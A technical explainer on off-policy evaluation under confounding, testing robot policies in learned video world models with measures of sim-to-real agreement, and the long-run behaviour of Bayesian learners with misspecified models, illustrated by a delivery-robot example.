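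The method works however wrong the world model is, but it requires the correct logging probabilities. It also requires overlap: the logging policy must sometimes take every action the target policy might take. Finally, it assumes that, given the recorded history, the logged action doesn't depend on anything else that affects later states or rewards. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) calls this assumption sequential ignorability.

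Long runs make the estimate very noisy. If each run contains ten coin tosses, only one run in 1,024 matches a policy that always goes outdoors, and that run gets a weight of 1,024. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n reduces the noise but adds some bias. Another remedy is to weight single steps instead of whole runs:

V̂ = (1/(1−γ)) × average of w(s, a) r

Here w(s, a) is the occupancy ratio, which is how often the target policy visits a state-action pair, with later visits discounted, divided by how often the pair appears in the data. Using w avoids the long product, but the recorded states have to be Markov, and the evaluator has to estimate w.

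Fitted Q-evaluation learns the target policy's Q-values directly. It starts with Q₀ = 0 and repeatedly fits a new function Qₖ₊₁(s, a) to the targets

r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₖ(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. The value estimate is the average Q-value of the target policy's actions in the starting states. The evaluator needs neither the logging probabilities nor a model of the transitions. But the recorded states have to be Markov, the data have to cover the target policy's actions, and the chosen class of functions has to be able to fit the targets in each round, because otherwise the errors feed into the next round.

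A fitted Q-function is hard to check on new data. An obvious test, the squared temporal-difference error, measures the squared gap between a Q-value and its target, but it can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose a robot sets off towards a bridge that is equally likely to be open, which earns it 10, or closed, which earns it 0, with no discounting. The true values are 5 at the start, 10 at the open bridge and 0 at the closed one. Their error is 25 per trip, because the first step's target is always 5 above or below the starting value. The wrong values 6, 8 and 3 have an average error of only 13 per trip. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that this can happen because squaring adds a variance term that differs between candidates.

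The doubly robust estimator combines a model with importance sampling. For a single decision, it averages

r̂(π) + ρ [r − r̂(a)]

over the records. Here r̂(π) is the reward the model predicts for the target policy, r̂(a) is its prediction for the logged action, and ρ = π(a)/b(a). The second term uses the logged rewards to correct the model. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the method to sequential problems, where the estimate from step t onwards is

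V̂ₜ = Σ π(a | sₜ) Q̂(sₜ, a) + ρₜ [rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

The estimator is unbiased if either the model or the logging probabilities are correct, as *GrowthHacker* (2025) notes for single decisions. The coin-toss courier's records show how this works when the evaluator may wrongly believe that the courier went outdoors with a probability of 40%:

| Estimate for "always outdoors" (true value 7) | Evaluator assumes 50% | Evaluator assumes 40% |
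|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 7 | 8.75 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 9 | 7 | 6.5 |

When both inputs are wrong, the doubly robust error is the model's error times the relative error in the weights, which here is 2 × 25% = 0.5. The error is therefore small if both inputs are nearly right. For problems without a fixed end, *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) gives a version that is accurate if either the occupancy ratio or the value function is accurate.

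### Logs from a courier who saw the rain

Now suppose the records come from the courier who checks the sky, goes outdoors on dry days and takes the covered route on rainy ones. Projected onto the robot's variables, they show outdoor trips on 70% of days, which always earned 10, and covered trips on 30% of days, which always earned 6. The true value of always going outdoors is 7, but every estimator gives 10:

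- The fitted model learns that outdoor trips earn 10, so simulating the policy gives 10.
- Importance sampling puts the probability of an outdoor trip at 0.7, so the estimate is 0.7 × (1/0.7) × 10 = 10.
- Fitted Q-evaluation fits the same one-day rewards and also gives 10.
- The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's 10 and adds a correction of 0.7 × (1/0.7) × (10 − 10) = 0.

The doubly robust estimator can't correct for the rain, even though it needs only one of its two models to be right. The rain is a confounder missing from the records, and Namkoong and colleagues point out that neither an outcome model nor importance weights can correct for such a confounder. The agreement among the four estimates shouldn't reassure the evaluator either, since all four leave out the rain.

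When the records include rain, they show that the courier never went outdoors in it, so the importance weight for such a trip would require dividing by zero. After projection removes the rain, the records seem to have good overlap because 70% of all trips were outdoors. If the courier had gone outdoors on 10% of rainy days, an evaluator with rain in the records could give those trips a weight of 10 and recover the correct value of 7. Without rain in the records, the estimate would still be 9.6.

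### Bounds from the size of the rewards

The evaluator can still derive an interval that certainly contains the true value, provided that rewards always lie between 0 and 10. On 70% of days, the courier went outdoors and earned 10. On the other 30%, nobody knows what the outdoor route would have earned, but it must have been between 0 and 10. The value of always going outdoors is therefore at least

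0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

and at most

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10

The truth is at the bottom of this interval, because the outdoor route really does earn 0 on every day the courier avoided it.

The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1990. Namkoong and colleagues describe them as too conservative to show whether one action is better than another. For the covered route, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and an upper limit of 1.8 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, so the two intervals overlap. The intervals always overlap when there are two actions, because if the logs contain action A on a share p of days, the lower limit for A can't exceed p times the maximum reward, and the upper limit for B is at least that much.

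Outside knowledge can settle the comparison. If the evaluator knows that the covered route earns 6 in any weather, then always taking it must be worse than always going outdoors, which is worth at least 7.

### Limited confounding and sequential problems

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) describes the sequential problem in a way that fits projection well, dividing the state into a recorded part and a hidden part. The logging policy may use both, while the policy under evaluation uses only the recorded part.

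To get narrower bounds, Namkoong and colleagues limit how strongly the hidden variable can influence the logged decisions. They assume that the odds of choosing one action over another differ by at most a factor of Γ between any two values of the hidden variable. If Γ = 1, the hidden variable has no influence on those decisions.

For example, suppose a less careful courier goes outdoors on 60% of dry days and 40% of rainy ones. The odds of going outdoors are 1.5 in dry weather and 0.67 in the rain, so Γ is 2.25. This courier goes outdoors on 54% of all days and earns an average of 7.78 on them, which is what the four estimators would report. An evaluator who knows Γ but not the weather can calculate bounds as follows:

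1. On logged outdoor days, a reward of 10 was 3.5 times as common as a reward of 0.
2. On the other 46% of days, the odds that the outdoor route would have earned 10 could be lower by a factor of up to 2.25, which makes them 1.56. The average on those days would then be 6.09.
3. The overall value is therefore at least 0.54 × 7.78 + 0.46 × 6.09 = 7.0.
4. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 instead gives an upper limit of 8.3.

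The range of the rewards alone would give an interval of 4.2 to 8.8. Naively dividing the importance-sampling estimate by Γ gives a lower limit of only 3.5. When rewards can take many values, Namkoong and colleagues obtain the tighter bound by fitting a regression that penalises overprediction Γ times as heavily as underprediction.

A small amount of confounding can cause very large errors if it affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with runs whose outcome is 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the actions taken. The logging policy has access to the outcome in advance and, with Γ = 2, picks action 1 with a probability of 59% when the outcome will be 1 and 41% when it will be 0. The true value of always taking action 1 is 0.5, but even with unlimited data, the estimate is 0.59 after one decision and 0.97 after ten.

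They therefore develop their bounds for cases where hidden information affects only one known decision. In their main example, a simulation of hospital patients with sepsis, unrecorded illnesses influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, and later decisions follow standard protocols. They compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Giving them was better in the simulation, and the simulated records had a confounding level of 5. The tighter bounds showed this for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the naive bounds could not separate the policies above 1.75. The simulations covered about five to ten steps, and beyond ten, too few logged runs resembled the target policy. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead derives bounds for problems with no fixed end and demonstrates them on a grid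 world.

Γ cannot be determined from the data, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions. If an evaluator asked the courier, who never goes outdoors in the rain, the answer would show that no finite Γ is large enough. This matters because the tighter bound would give a value of 10 for any finite Γ. That bound assumes that an outcome absent from the logged outdoor days could not have occurred on the other days either.

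### Checking coverage

A common check on importance weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². It equals the number of records if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as one record dominates. Van der Laan and colleagues discard any estimated occupancy ratio that gives an effective sample size below 5% of the number of records, or below 50 for 1,000 records. They cap the remaining ratios at 50, select one and flatten it by taking its fifth root, which turns a weight of 32 into 2. This adds bias, but it substantially reduced errors in their main tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

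*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares a fitted model's prediction error on held-out records with the disagreement between several versions of the model. If the error is much larger than the disagreement and doesn't shrink as data accumulate, the versions agree on wrong predictions. If the disagreement is large along the target policy's simulated runs, those runs have probably reached situations that the records hardly cover.

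The careful courier's projected records pass all of these checks. The effective sample size is 70% of the number of records, every version of the model predicts a reward of 10 outdoors, and the prediction error on held-out records is zero. The checks can only detect gaps in the variables that the evaluator recorded.

A few randomised decisions are a better test for hidden confounding. If the robot goes outdoors for ten days whatever the weather, there is a 97% chance of rain on at least one day, and a single reward of 0 would refute the forecast of 10. If this is too dangerous, the evaluator should ask what the courier could see that was not recorded.

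### Benchmark results

Researchers test these estimators in simulators, where they can run each target policy and find its true value. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), for example, uses ten target policies per task and measures the estimation errors, how well the estimates rank the policies, and the regret from choosing the policy with the highest estimate.

Importance sampling has often done badly in practice despite needing no world model. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that earlier versions often failed to beat simulation in an approximate model. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* found something similar when it used estimators to choose between training settings on ten tasks. It counted the tasks on which an estimator's scores had a statistically significant correlation above 0.5 with the true returns:

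| Estimator | Tasks out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Simulation in fitted models | 6 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 4 |
| Doubly robust | 1 |
| Importance sampling | 1 |
| DualDICE (occupancy ratios) | 0 |

On two of the tasks, importance sampling had a correlation of −0.66, so policies with higher scores tended to be worse. The paper's own simulation method also had strongly negative correlations on two tasks outside these ten.

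The paper also compared the size of the errors from simulation and fitted Q-evaluation. The simulation estimate, which was the median return across several fitted models, was wrong by an average of 120 on Half-Cheetah (a simulated running robot), while fitted Q-evaluation was wrong by 470. On Hopper the errors were 70 and 550. The test conditions favoured simulation because the researchers had collected data covering poor, medium and expert behaviour, and because the Half-Cheetah average includes only the dataset sizes at which their own check on the models gave a good result.

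Van der Laan and colleagues tested ways to choose among versions of fitted Q-evaluation. Their method uses the fact that the true Q-function's temporal-difference errors average to zero in every situation, even when individual errors are large. They multiply each candidate's errors by its difference from another candidate and average the products over held-out records. They then subtract a penalty for large differences and choose the candidate with the smallest worst-case score. The table shows the average error in the estimated policy value for this method and for choosing by squared temporal-difference error.

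| Method of choosing | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

Even with the better method, the error was about three times as large when coverage was poor. The DeepOPE column covers 220 combinations of simulated robots, datasets and target policies, with 60 versions of fitted Q-evaluation for each. Its errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst target policies' values. An average error of 0.60 is very large, since always guessing the midpoint between those two values would never be wrong by more than 0.5. A rival method that also compares candidates in pairs did no better than 0.59. As of October 2026, fitted Q-evaluation can still be badly wrong on standard benchmarks, even with a good way of choosing between versions.

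### A regret bound for learning from logs

An agent can also learn its policy from logged data, and *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* bounds the expected regret of doing so with a misspecified model. The agent in the theorem forms a Bayesian posterior over models and looks for the policy with the highest average value under it. For large enough datasets, the regret against the optimal policy is at most

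2R_max √(1 − exp(−C [d²/((1−γ)N) + ε_miss/(1−γ)])) + ε_Bayes

The printed theorem has the square root and the exponential in the wrong order, and this is the form that its proof derives. The symbols have these meanings:

- R_max is the largest possible regret, the range of the rewards divided by 1−γ.
- C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.
- d is the number of parameters in the model.
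- N is the number of logged transitions.
- ε_miss is the misspecification of the model class, in Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- ε_Bayes is the value the agent loses under its own posterior by not finding the best policy.

More data shrinks only the term with N. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the bound is still 2R_max √(1 − exp(−C ε_miss/(1−γ))). If C is 1 and γ is 0.99, a misspecification of 0.001 leaves a bound of 62% of the maximum regret, and one above about 0.003 makes the bound uninformative. When misspecification is small, this remaining bound, as a share of R_max, grows with the square root of the effective horizon, while the corresponding term in an earlier bound for a method called MOReL grows in direct proportion to the horizon. The paper warns that such bounds have limited practical use because they depend on unknown constants.

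The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the data represent the situations the agent will encounter under its policies. The careful courier's projected records violate both assumptions. A model in which outdoor trips always earn 10 fits those records perfectly, so an evaluator who estimated ε_miss from them would get zero.

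## Testing policies inside learned world models

Robotics researchers increasingly test policies inside video models trained on recordings of robots. Real trials are slow and need constant human attention. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites a project that spent 100 hours of human work on 2,500 real trials. A simulated trial needs only a starting image and computing time. But the simulator is itself a learned world model and can have any of the faults such models have, so evaluators have to compare its results with real trials before relying on it.

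### How a simulated trial works

The video models in these tests are action-conditioned, which means that they predict future camera images from past images and the robot's actions. Developers usually take a general video generator and train it further on robot recordings. A trial then has five steps:

1. The evaluator gives the policy an image of a real starting scene and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl".
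2. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions, covering perhaps a second.
3. The model generates the images that the robot's cameras would record during those actions.
4. The policy receives the latest generated image and chooses its next actions, and so on until the time runs out.
5. A person or a program watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

The policy's simulated success rate is the share of trials that succeed. The evaluator measures this rate for several policies, runs the same policies on a real robot, and compares the simulated and real success rates.

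Some researchers leave out the fourth step. Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, replayed a real robot's recorded actions in the world model and checked whether the generated video ended the same way as the real trial. Engineers call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the policy reacts to the generated images. The open-loop test is easier to pass because a wrong image cannot change the policy's actions, but it saves no real trials, since the recorded actions come from them.

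### Measures of agreement

Suppose an evaluator has tested three policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the real and simulated success rates of policy i, with averages r̄ and s̄. The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

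The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Here it is 0.86. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, and it is only 0.5 because the simulator ranks B above A.

The mean absolute gap is the average of |rᵢ − sᵢ|, which is (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.1)/3 = 0.15.

Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the evaluator finds the policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. The largest difference is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

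An evaluator who chose the policy with the highest simulated success rate would pick B and lose 0.2 compared with A, despite the correlation of 0.86. Since the test is often used to choose a policy, evaluators should report this loss along with the correlation.

Simulated success rates can also be inaccurate even when they correlate highly with the real ones. A simulator that halved every success rate would have perfect Pearson and Spearman correlations and an MMRV of zero, but it would give policy A a success rate of 0.4 instead of 0.8. It would still identify the best of the three policies, but it would badly mislead an evaluator who wanted to know whether A was reliable enough to use. A small gap between real and simulated rates doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. If the real rates were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 and the simulated ones were 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, the mean gap would be under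 0.03 but the correlation would be −1.

### Results on real robots

*PlayWorld* tested 18 policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each. The policies had two designs and had learned from human demonstrations that varied in number and quality, so their success rates differed widely. In closed-loop trials, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.88. The world model had learned from 30 hours of "play", in which a robot attempted tasks suggested by a vision-language model (a program that takes images and text). The recordings therefore include missed grasps, slips and collisions as well as successes.

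Google DeepMind ran a larger test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), with eight versions of its policy for a two-armed robot, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. Its simulator, built on the video generator Veo, predicted how the policies would compare in familiar scenes and in scenes the researchers had edited to add new objects or backgrounds. *PlayWorld* notes that earlier simulators, including this one, mostly dealt with low-contact tasks that test whether the robot follows instructions. Grasping and sliding are harder to simulate because a small error in the timing of contact can change the result.

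Jain and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning helps. They trained their model on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and then fine-tuned it on 250 runs of five tasks, which included stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans. They tested it on two policies, with 20 trials per task:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.56 | 0.86 |
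| Spearman correlation | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| MMRV | 0.155 | 0.035 |

The root-mean-square error, which resembles the mean absolute gap but gives more weight to large errors, was still 19 percentage points after fine-tuning. Each simulated run replayed a real one, so bad luck in a small number of trials cannot explain this. The errors must come from the model or from the people who labelled its videos. The fine-tuning runs came from one of the two tested policies doing the same five tasks, so the improvement may be smaller for a new task or a very different policy.

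A correlation that pools several tasks can be misleading too. Suppose the results for two policies were as follows:

| Task and policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, policy A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy task, policy B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard task, policy A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard task, policy B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.95, even though the wrong policy looks best in the simulator on both tasks. The correlation is high because the simulated rates correctly reflect which task is harder. To choose between policies, evaluators should calculate agreement separately for each task, or first average each policy's results over the same tasks.

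Ma and colleagues report that GigaWorld-1 improves on a strong general-purpose video model by 14.9% on their "core evaluator-alignment metric". This metric averages six measures of the generated video, such as image quality and how closely the robot's arm follows the recorded path, and doesn't compare success rates. The researchers compared those separately in closed-loop tests on four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding a paper box. GigaWorld-1's simulated success rates were closer to the real ones than those of models from a public challenge. This is better evidence that the model can evaluate policies, though it covers only four tasks.

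### Agreement with another simulator

*PrimeSim* reports the closest agreement, but its reference is LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. The researchers ran eight policies closed-loop from the same 300 starting states in both LIBERO and their world model. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO, and the two sets of success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.99. The mean absolute gap between them was 2.8 percentage points, and the largest was 7.0.

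The chance of ranking eight policies correctly by guessing is 1 in 40,320, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But an evaluator could have run these policies in LIBERO itself, where a program can read the true position of every object, so the result matters mainly as a sign of what learned simulators might do on real robots. The paper says that this remains to be shown, since all of its closed-loop evidence comes from simulation. LIBERO's clean images and simplified physics are probably also easier for a video model to imitate than a real workshop.

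### Why simulated success rates are too high or too low

A simulator can make two kinds of mistake about the outcome of a trial. Let p be a policy's real success rate, a the share of its real successes that fail in the simulator, and b the share of its real failures that succeed there. Its simulated success rate is then

s = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

The simulator overestimates a policy's success rate if b(1 − p) is greater than ap. The same simulator can underestimate good policies and overestimate bad ones. For example, if a and b are both 0.2, it estimates a success rate of 0.74 for a policy whose real rate is 0.9, and 0.32 for one whose real rate is 0.2.

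World models trained on human demonstrations often predict success when a robot would fail, because the demonstrations contain few failures. The careful courier's records had a similar gap, since they contained no outdoor trips in the rain. *PlayWorld* compared a model trained on six hours of demonstrations with one trained on six hours of robot play. Their visual errors were almost the same on videos of successful runs (0.084 and 0.082), but on missed grasps the error was 0.080 for the demonstration-trained model and 0.066 for the play-trained one. When a gripper closed beside an object, the demonstration-trained model often showed it picking the object up anyway. Ma and colleagues found the same bias in several challenge models, whose videos looked plausible but made the results of poor actions look too good.

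Other simulators turn successes into failures. Before fine-tuning, the model built by Jain and colleagues tended to underestimate how well the policies performed, and so did an older model, Ctrl-World. In one task, moving a towel into a basket, Ctrl-World lost track of the towel after about 12 seconds, so it could not show the robot succeeding. A success requires the model to get every important contact right, while a failed attempt often still looks like a failure after the model makes a mistake.

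This kind of error lowers the scores of good policies most, because they have more successes to lose. For example, the three best policies in *PrimeSim* had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in LIBERO, but the comparison model's estimates were 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. The model therefore ranked the best policy last of the three, even though it had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 over all eight policies.

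If a and b were the same for every policy, the simulated success rates would be a linear function of the real ones, and the ranking would be correct as long as a + b was below 1. The ranking can go wrong when the simulator models some policies' behaviour more accurately than others'. Suppose policy A succeeds 80% of the time, often by grasping an object twice, and the simulator shows a quarter of its successes as failures. Policy B succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise lets the object slip, but the simulator shows half of these slips as successes. If there are no other errors, the simulated success rates are 60% for A and 80% for B, which reverses their ranking.

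A world model's mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50% of real trials, and the model turns 30% of the successes into failures and 30% of the failures into successes. The simulated success rate is still 50%, although 30% of the trials have the wrong outcome. Evaluators should therefore compare how policies fail as well as how often. *PlayWorld* did this for several policies and found that the simulated mix of failures broadly matched the real one.

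### Errors over long runs

Mistakes build up as the model predicts from its own earlier images. Jain and colleagues used tasks that sometimes needed more than 40 predictions in a row. If a model had a 1% chance of a decisive mistake at each prediction, 33% of runs with 40 predictions would contain at least one. In closed-loop trials, a wrong image can also make the policy choose an action it would not have taken in the real scene.

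Ma and colleagues measured this decline over 40 seconds of generated video using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares generated images with real ones pixel by pixel. Each drop of 3 decibels means that the squared error has roughly doubled.

| Video model | First 8 seconds | Last 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 14.1 | 6.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.5 | 13.4 |
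| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.8 | 17.4 |

The three models without added memory were almost equally accurate at first, but their accuracy differed greatly by the end, so a test on short clips would not have shown which one to use for long tasks. The added memory keeps the first image and a selection of later ones available to the model, which helps it retain information about what the scene contains.

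Training a model on its own output also helps, because the model learns to continue from slightly wrong images. In ten test runs lasting 61 to 105 seconds, a version of *PrimeSim* trained this way only on short clips lost 18.3 decibels between the start and the end. Training on whole episodes reduced the drop to 8.4 decibels, and a better-organised memory reduced it to 6.0.

These figures are only indirect evidence about policy evaluation. A carrot that lands just outside the bowl changes very few pixels but turns a success into a failure. Some video measures even give bad simulators higher scores. Among the challenge entries that Ma and colleagues analysed, background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with human scores of how well a model reproduced real trials. A model that generates a frozen picture has a perfectly stable background but does not respond to the robot's actions. To find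 out how long a simulator can be trusted, the evaluator should compare simulated and real success rates separately for short and long tasks.

### Who decides what counts as success

Jain and colleagues had people label the generated videos. This is slow, and blurry videos in which the object changes shape are hard to judge. *PrimeSim* used an image classifier instead and counted a trial as successful if the classifier detected success in any frame. Under this rule, a single false detection turns a failed trial into a success. If a classifier wrongly reported success in 0.1% of frames, independently from one frame to the next, it would pass 18% of failed trials with 200 frames. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but evaluators who use such a rule should check how many failed trials it passes.

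Vision-language models are a third option. Ma and colleagues trained one to imitate human annotators, who scored each generated run from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 means the run had the same outcome as the real one, and a score of 0 or 1 means it didn't. Within each pair of scores, the higher one means a better video. On more than 5,000 videos, the model gave the same score as the annotators 87.8% of the time and was within one point 99.2% of the time. A score that is off by one point can still misclassify the outcome, for example when the model gives a 2 to a run that the annotators gave a 1.

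Automatic judges have particular trouble with fine details. Jain and colleagues trained their model's reward predictions on scores from an existing reward model, and found that it sometimes failed to detect whether the robot had placed a marker precisely. When Ma and colleagues asked an ordinary vision-language model to rate the physical realism of contacts, its ratings correlated at −0.11 with the human scores.

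Errors by the judge distort measured success rates just as errors in the simulator do. If a judge rejects 10% of successes and accepts 10% of failures, a policy with a true success rate of 0.9 will have a measured rate of 0.82. The evaluator can measure the judge's error rates by giving it videos of real trials with known outcomes. Without this check, the evaluator can't tell whether a gap between simulated and real success rates comes from the video model or the judge.

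### Few policies and few trials

With 20 trials, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time is typically off by 11 percentage points. With 50 trials, it is typically off by 7. This noise lowers the correlation between real and simulated success rates even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose the true success rates of a large group of policies average 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy, as in *PlayWorld*, a perfect simulator would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.91. The 0.88 that *PlayWorld* reports may therefore be close to the result a perfect simulator would get.

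If the standard deviation were only 10 points, the same perfect simulator would have a correlation of about 0.55. A study can therefore raise its correlation by including some very good and very bad policies, which makes correlations from different studies hard to compare. An evaluator choosing between similar policies should test the simulator on similar policies, with more trials of each.

Testing fewer policies makes the estimate of the correlation less precise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.88 from 18 policies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.95. The same correlation from eight policies would have an interval of 0.45 to 0.98. Jain and colleagues tested two policies on five tasks, which gives ten pairs of success rates. Even if we treat these pairs as independent, the interval for their fine-tuned model is 0.51 to 0.97.

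Policies trained inside a world model need a separate check, since they may exploit its errors. *PrimeSim* reports a short test in which the world model's estimates were close to the results in LIBERO. After 200 training steps in the model, a policy's success rate in LIBERO had risen from 61.7% to 73.2%, while the estimated rate had risen from 60.1% to 71.9%. *PlayWorld* reports more mixed results on real robots. Some policies that learned to exploit errors in a weaker model still did well on the robot, but prolonged training could raise success in the model while lowering it on the robot. The paper recommends using real trials to decide when to stop training.

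## Reading the regret of a learner whose models are all wrong

Many agents keep learning after deployment, so their evaluator sees a curve of cumulative regret instead of a score for one finished policy. If one of the agent's models is true and the agent explores enough, the curve should flatten. If all of its models are wrong, the curve may still flatten, or it may climb at a steady rate forever.

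### What Bayesian updating converges to

Consider an agent that chooses between two actions, each of which earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent considers only two models, and neither is true:

| | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
| A-model | 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| B-model | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |

After each result, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the A-model by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to that result. A success with action A triples the odds (0.6/0.2) and a failure halves them (0.4/0.8). A success with action B multiplies them by 0.6 and a failure by 1.4. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is therefore

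Action A: 0.30 ln 3 + 0.70 ln 0.5 = −0.156

Action B: 0.35 ln 0.6 + 0.65 ln 1.4 = +0.040

Each of these averages is a difference between the two models' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the environment. Trying A favours the B-model because A fails more often than the A-model predicts, while trying B favours the A-model.

If a fixed schedule chooses the actions, the log-odds drift in one direction, and the agent becomes certain of the model with the smallest divergence from the environment, averaged over the scheduled actions. The statistician Robert Berk described this limit in 1966. If half the scheduled actions are A, the average drift is −0.058 per step and the agent ends up with the B-model. If only a tenth are A, the drift is +0.020 and the agent ends up with the A-model in the same environment. The drift changes sign when A makes up 20.4% of the schedule.

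Using the closest model may also lead to the wrong action. Suppose the delivery robot has a cautious model, which predicts average rewards of 6 on the covered route and 5 outdoors, and a bold model, which predicts 4 and 10. Both treat rewards as normally distributed with the same spread, so the model whose average is nearer the truth fits better. The true averages are 6 and 7, so the cautious model fits better on both routes. The robot becomes certain of the cautious model and always takes the covered route, losing an average of 1.0 a day compared with going outdoors, which it would have done under the bold model.

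### Berk–Nash equilibrium

When the agent chooses its own actions, its beliefs determine its actions, and its actions determine which model is closest. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the points at which this loop can come to rest. For a single agent, a strategy σ, which gives each action x a probability σ(x), is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

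1. Every action that the strategy uses is optimal under the belief.
2. The belief gives positive probability only to models θ that minimise

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × (divergence of model θ from the environment after action x)

Actions that the agent never takes have no weight in this sum, so its beliefs about them can be badly wrong. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes. They also prove that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but it may not converge. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that the key to predicting the agent's behaviour is how often it has taken each action so far. An evaluator should therefore record these frequencies along with the regret.

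A wrong model does not always lead to regret. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a worker who faces a progressive income tax but believes the marginal rate is constant. If the worker fits a straight line to past tax bills, and random shocks to income are normally distributed, the slope equals the true average marginal rate at the chosen level of effort, so the worker still chooses the best effort. But a worker who mistakes the average tax rate for the marginal rate works too much.

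In another example, a monopolist can charge 2, which brings average sales of 34, or 10, which brings average sales of 2. It believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but the lines it considers don't include the true one. If it always charged 2, the best-fitting line would make 10 look like the better price, and if it always charged 10, the best-fitting lines would make 2 look better. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36. Revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, so compared with always charging 2, the monopolist loses an average of 48/36, or about 1.33, per period forever.

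### Settling and cycling

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies the long-run outcomes for agents that use Thompson sampling. At each step, the agent draws a model at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that is best in that model. When the agent has two models that recommend different actions, there are three main outcomes. The table illustrates them by varying the true success rates while keeping the A-model and B-model fixed.

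| Outcome | True rates of A and B | What the agent does | Long-run regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming: each model gains support when the agent follows it | 0.40, 0.45 | Settles on A or B, depending on early luck | 0.05 or 0 |
| Dominance: both actions support the same model | 0.30, 0.45 | Settles on B | 0 |
| Self-defeating: each model loses support when the agent follows it | 0.30, 0.35 | Switches forever | 0.01 |

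Dai and colleagues list zero regret whenever one model is dominant, but this holds only if that model recommends the better action. The delivery robot's cautious model is dominant, and the robot still has a regret of 1.0 a day.

In the self-defeating case, the share of steps on which the agent takes A follows from the two drifts. If the agent took A more often than this share, the log-odds would fall and it would take A less. If it took A less often, they would rise. The long-run share α therefore satisfies

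−0.156α + 0.040(1 − α) = 0

which gives α = 0.204. Each use of A loses 0.05 on average, so the regret is 0.204 × 0.05, or about 0.01 per step. This is a loss of about 100 successes in 10,000 steps. An agent that always took the action with the higher expected reward would have the same long-run share, because it would switch actions whenever the other model became more probable.

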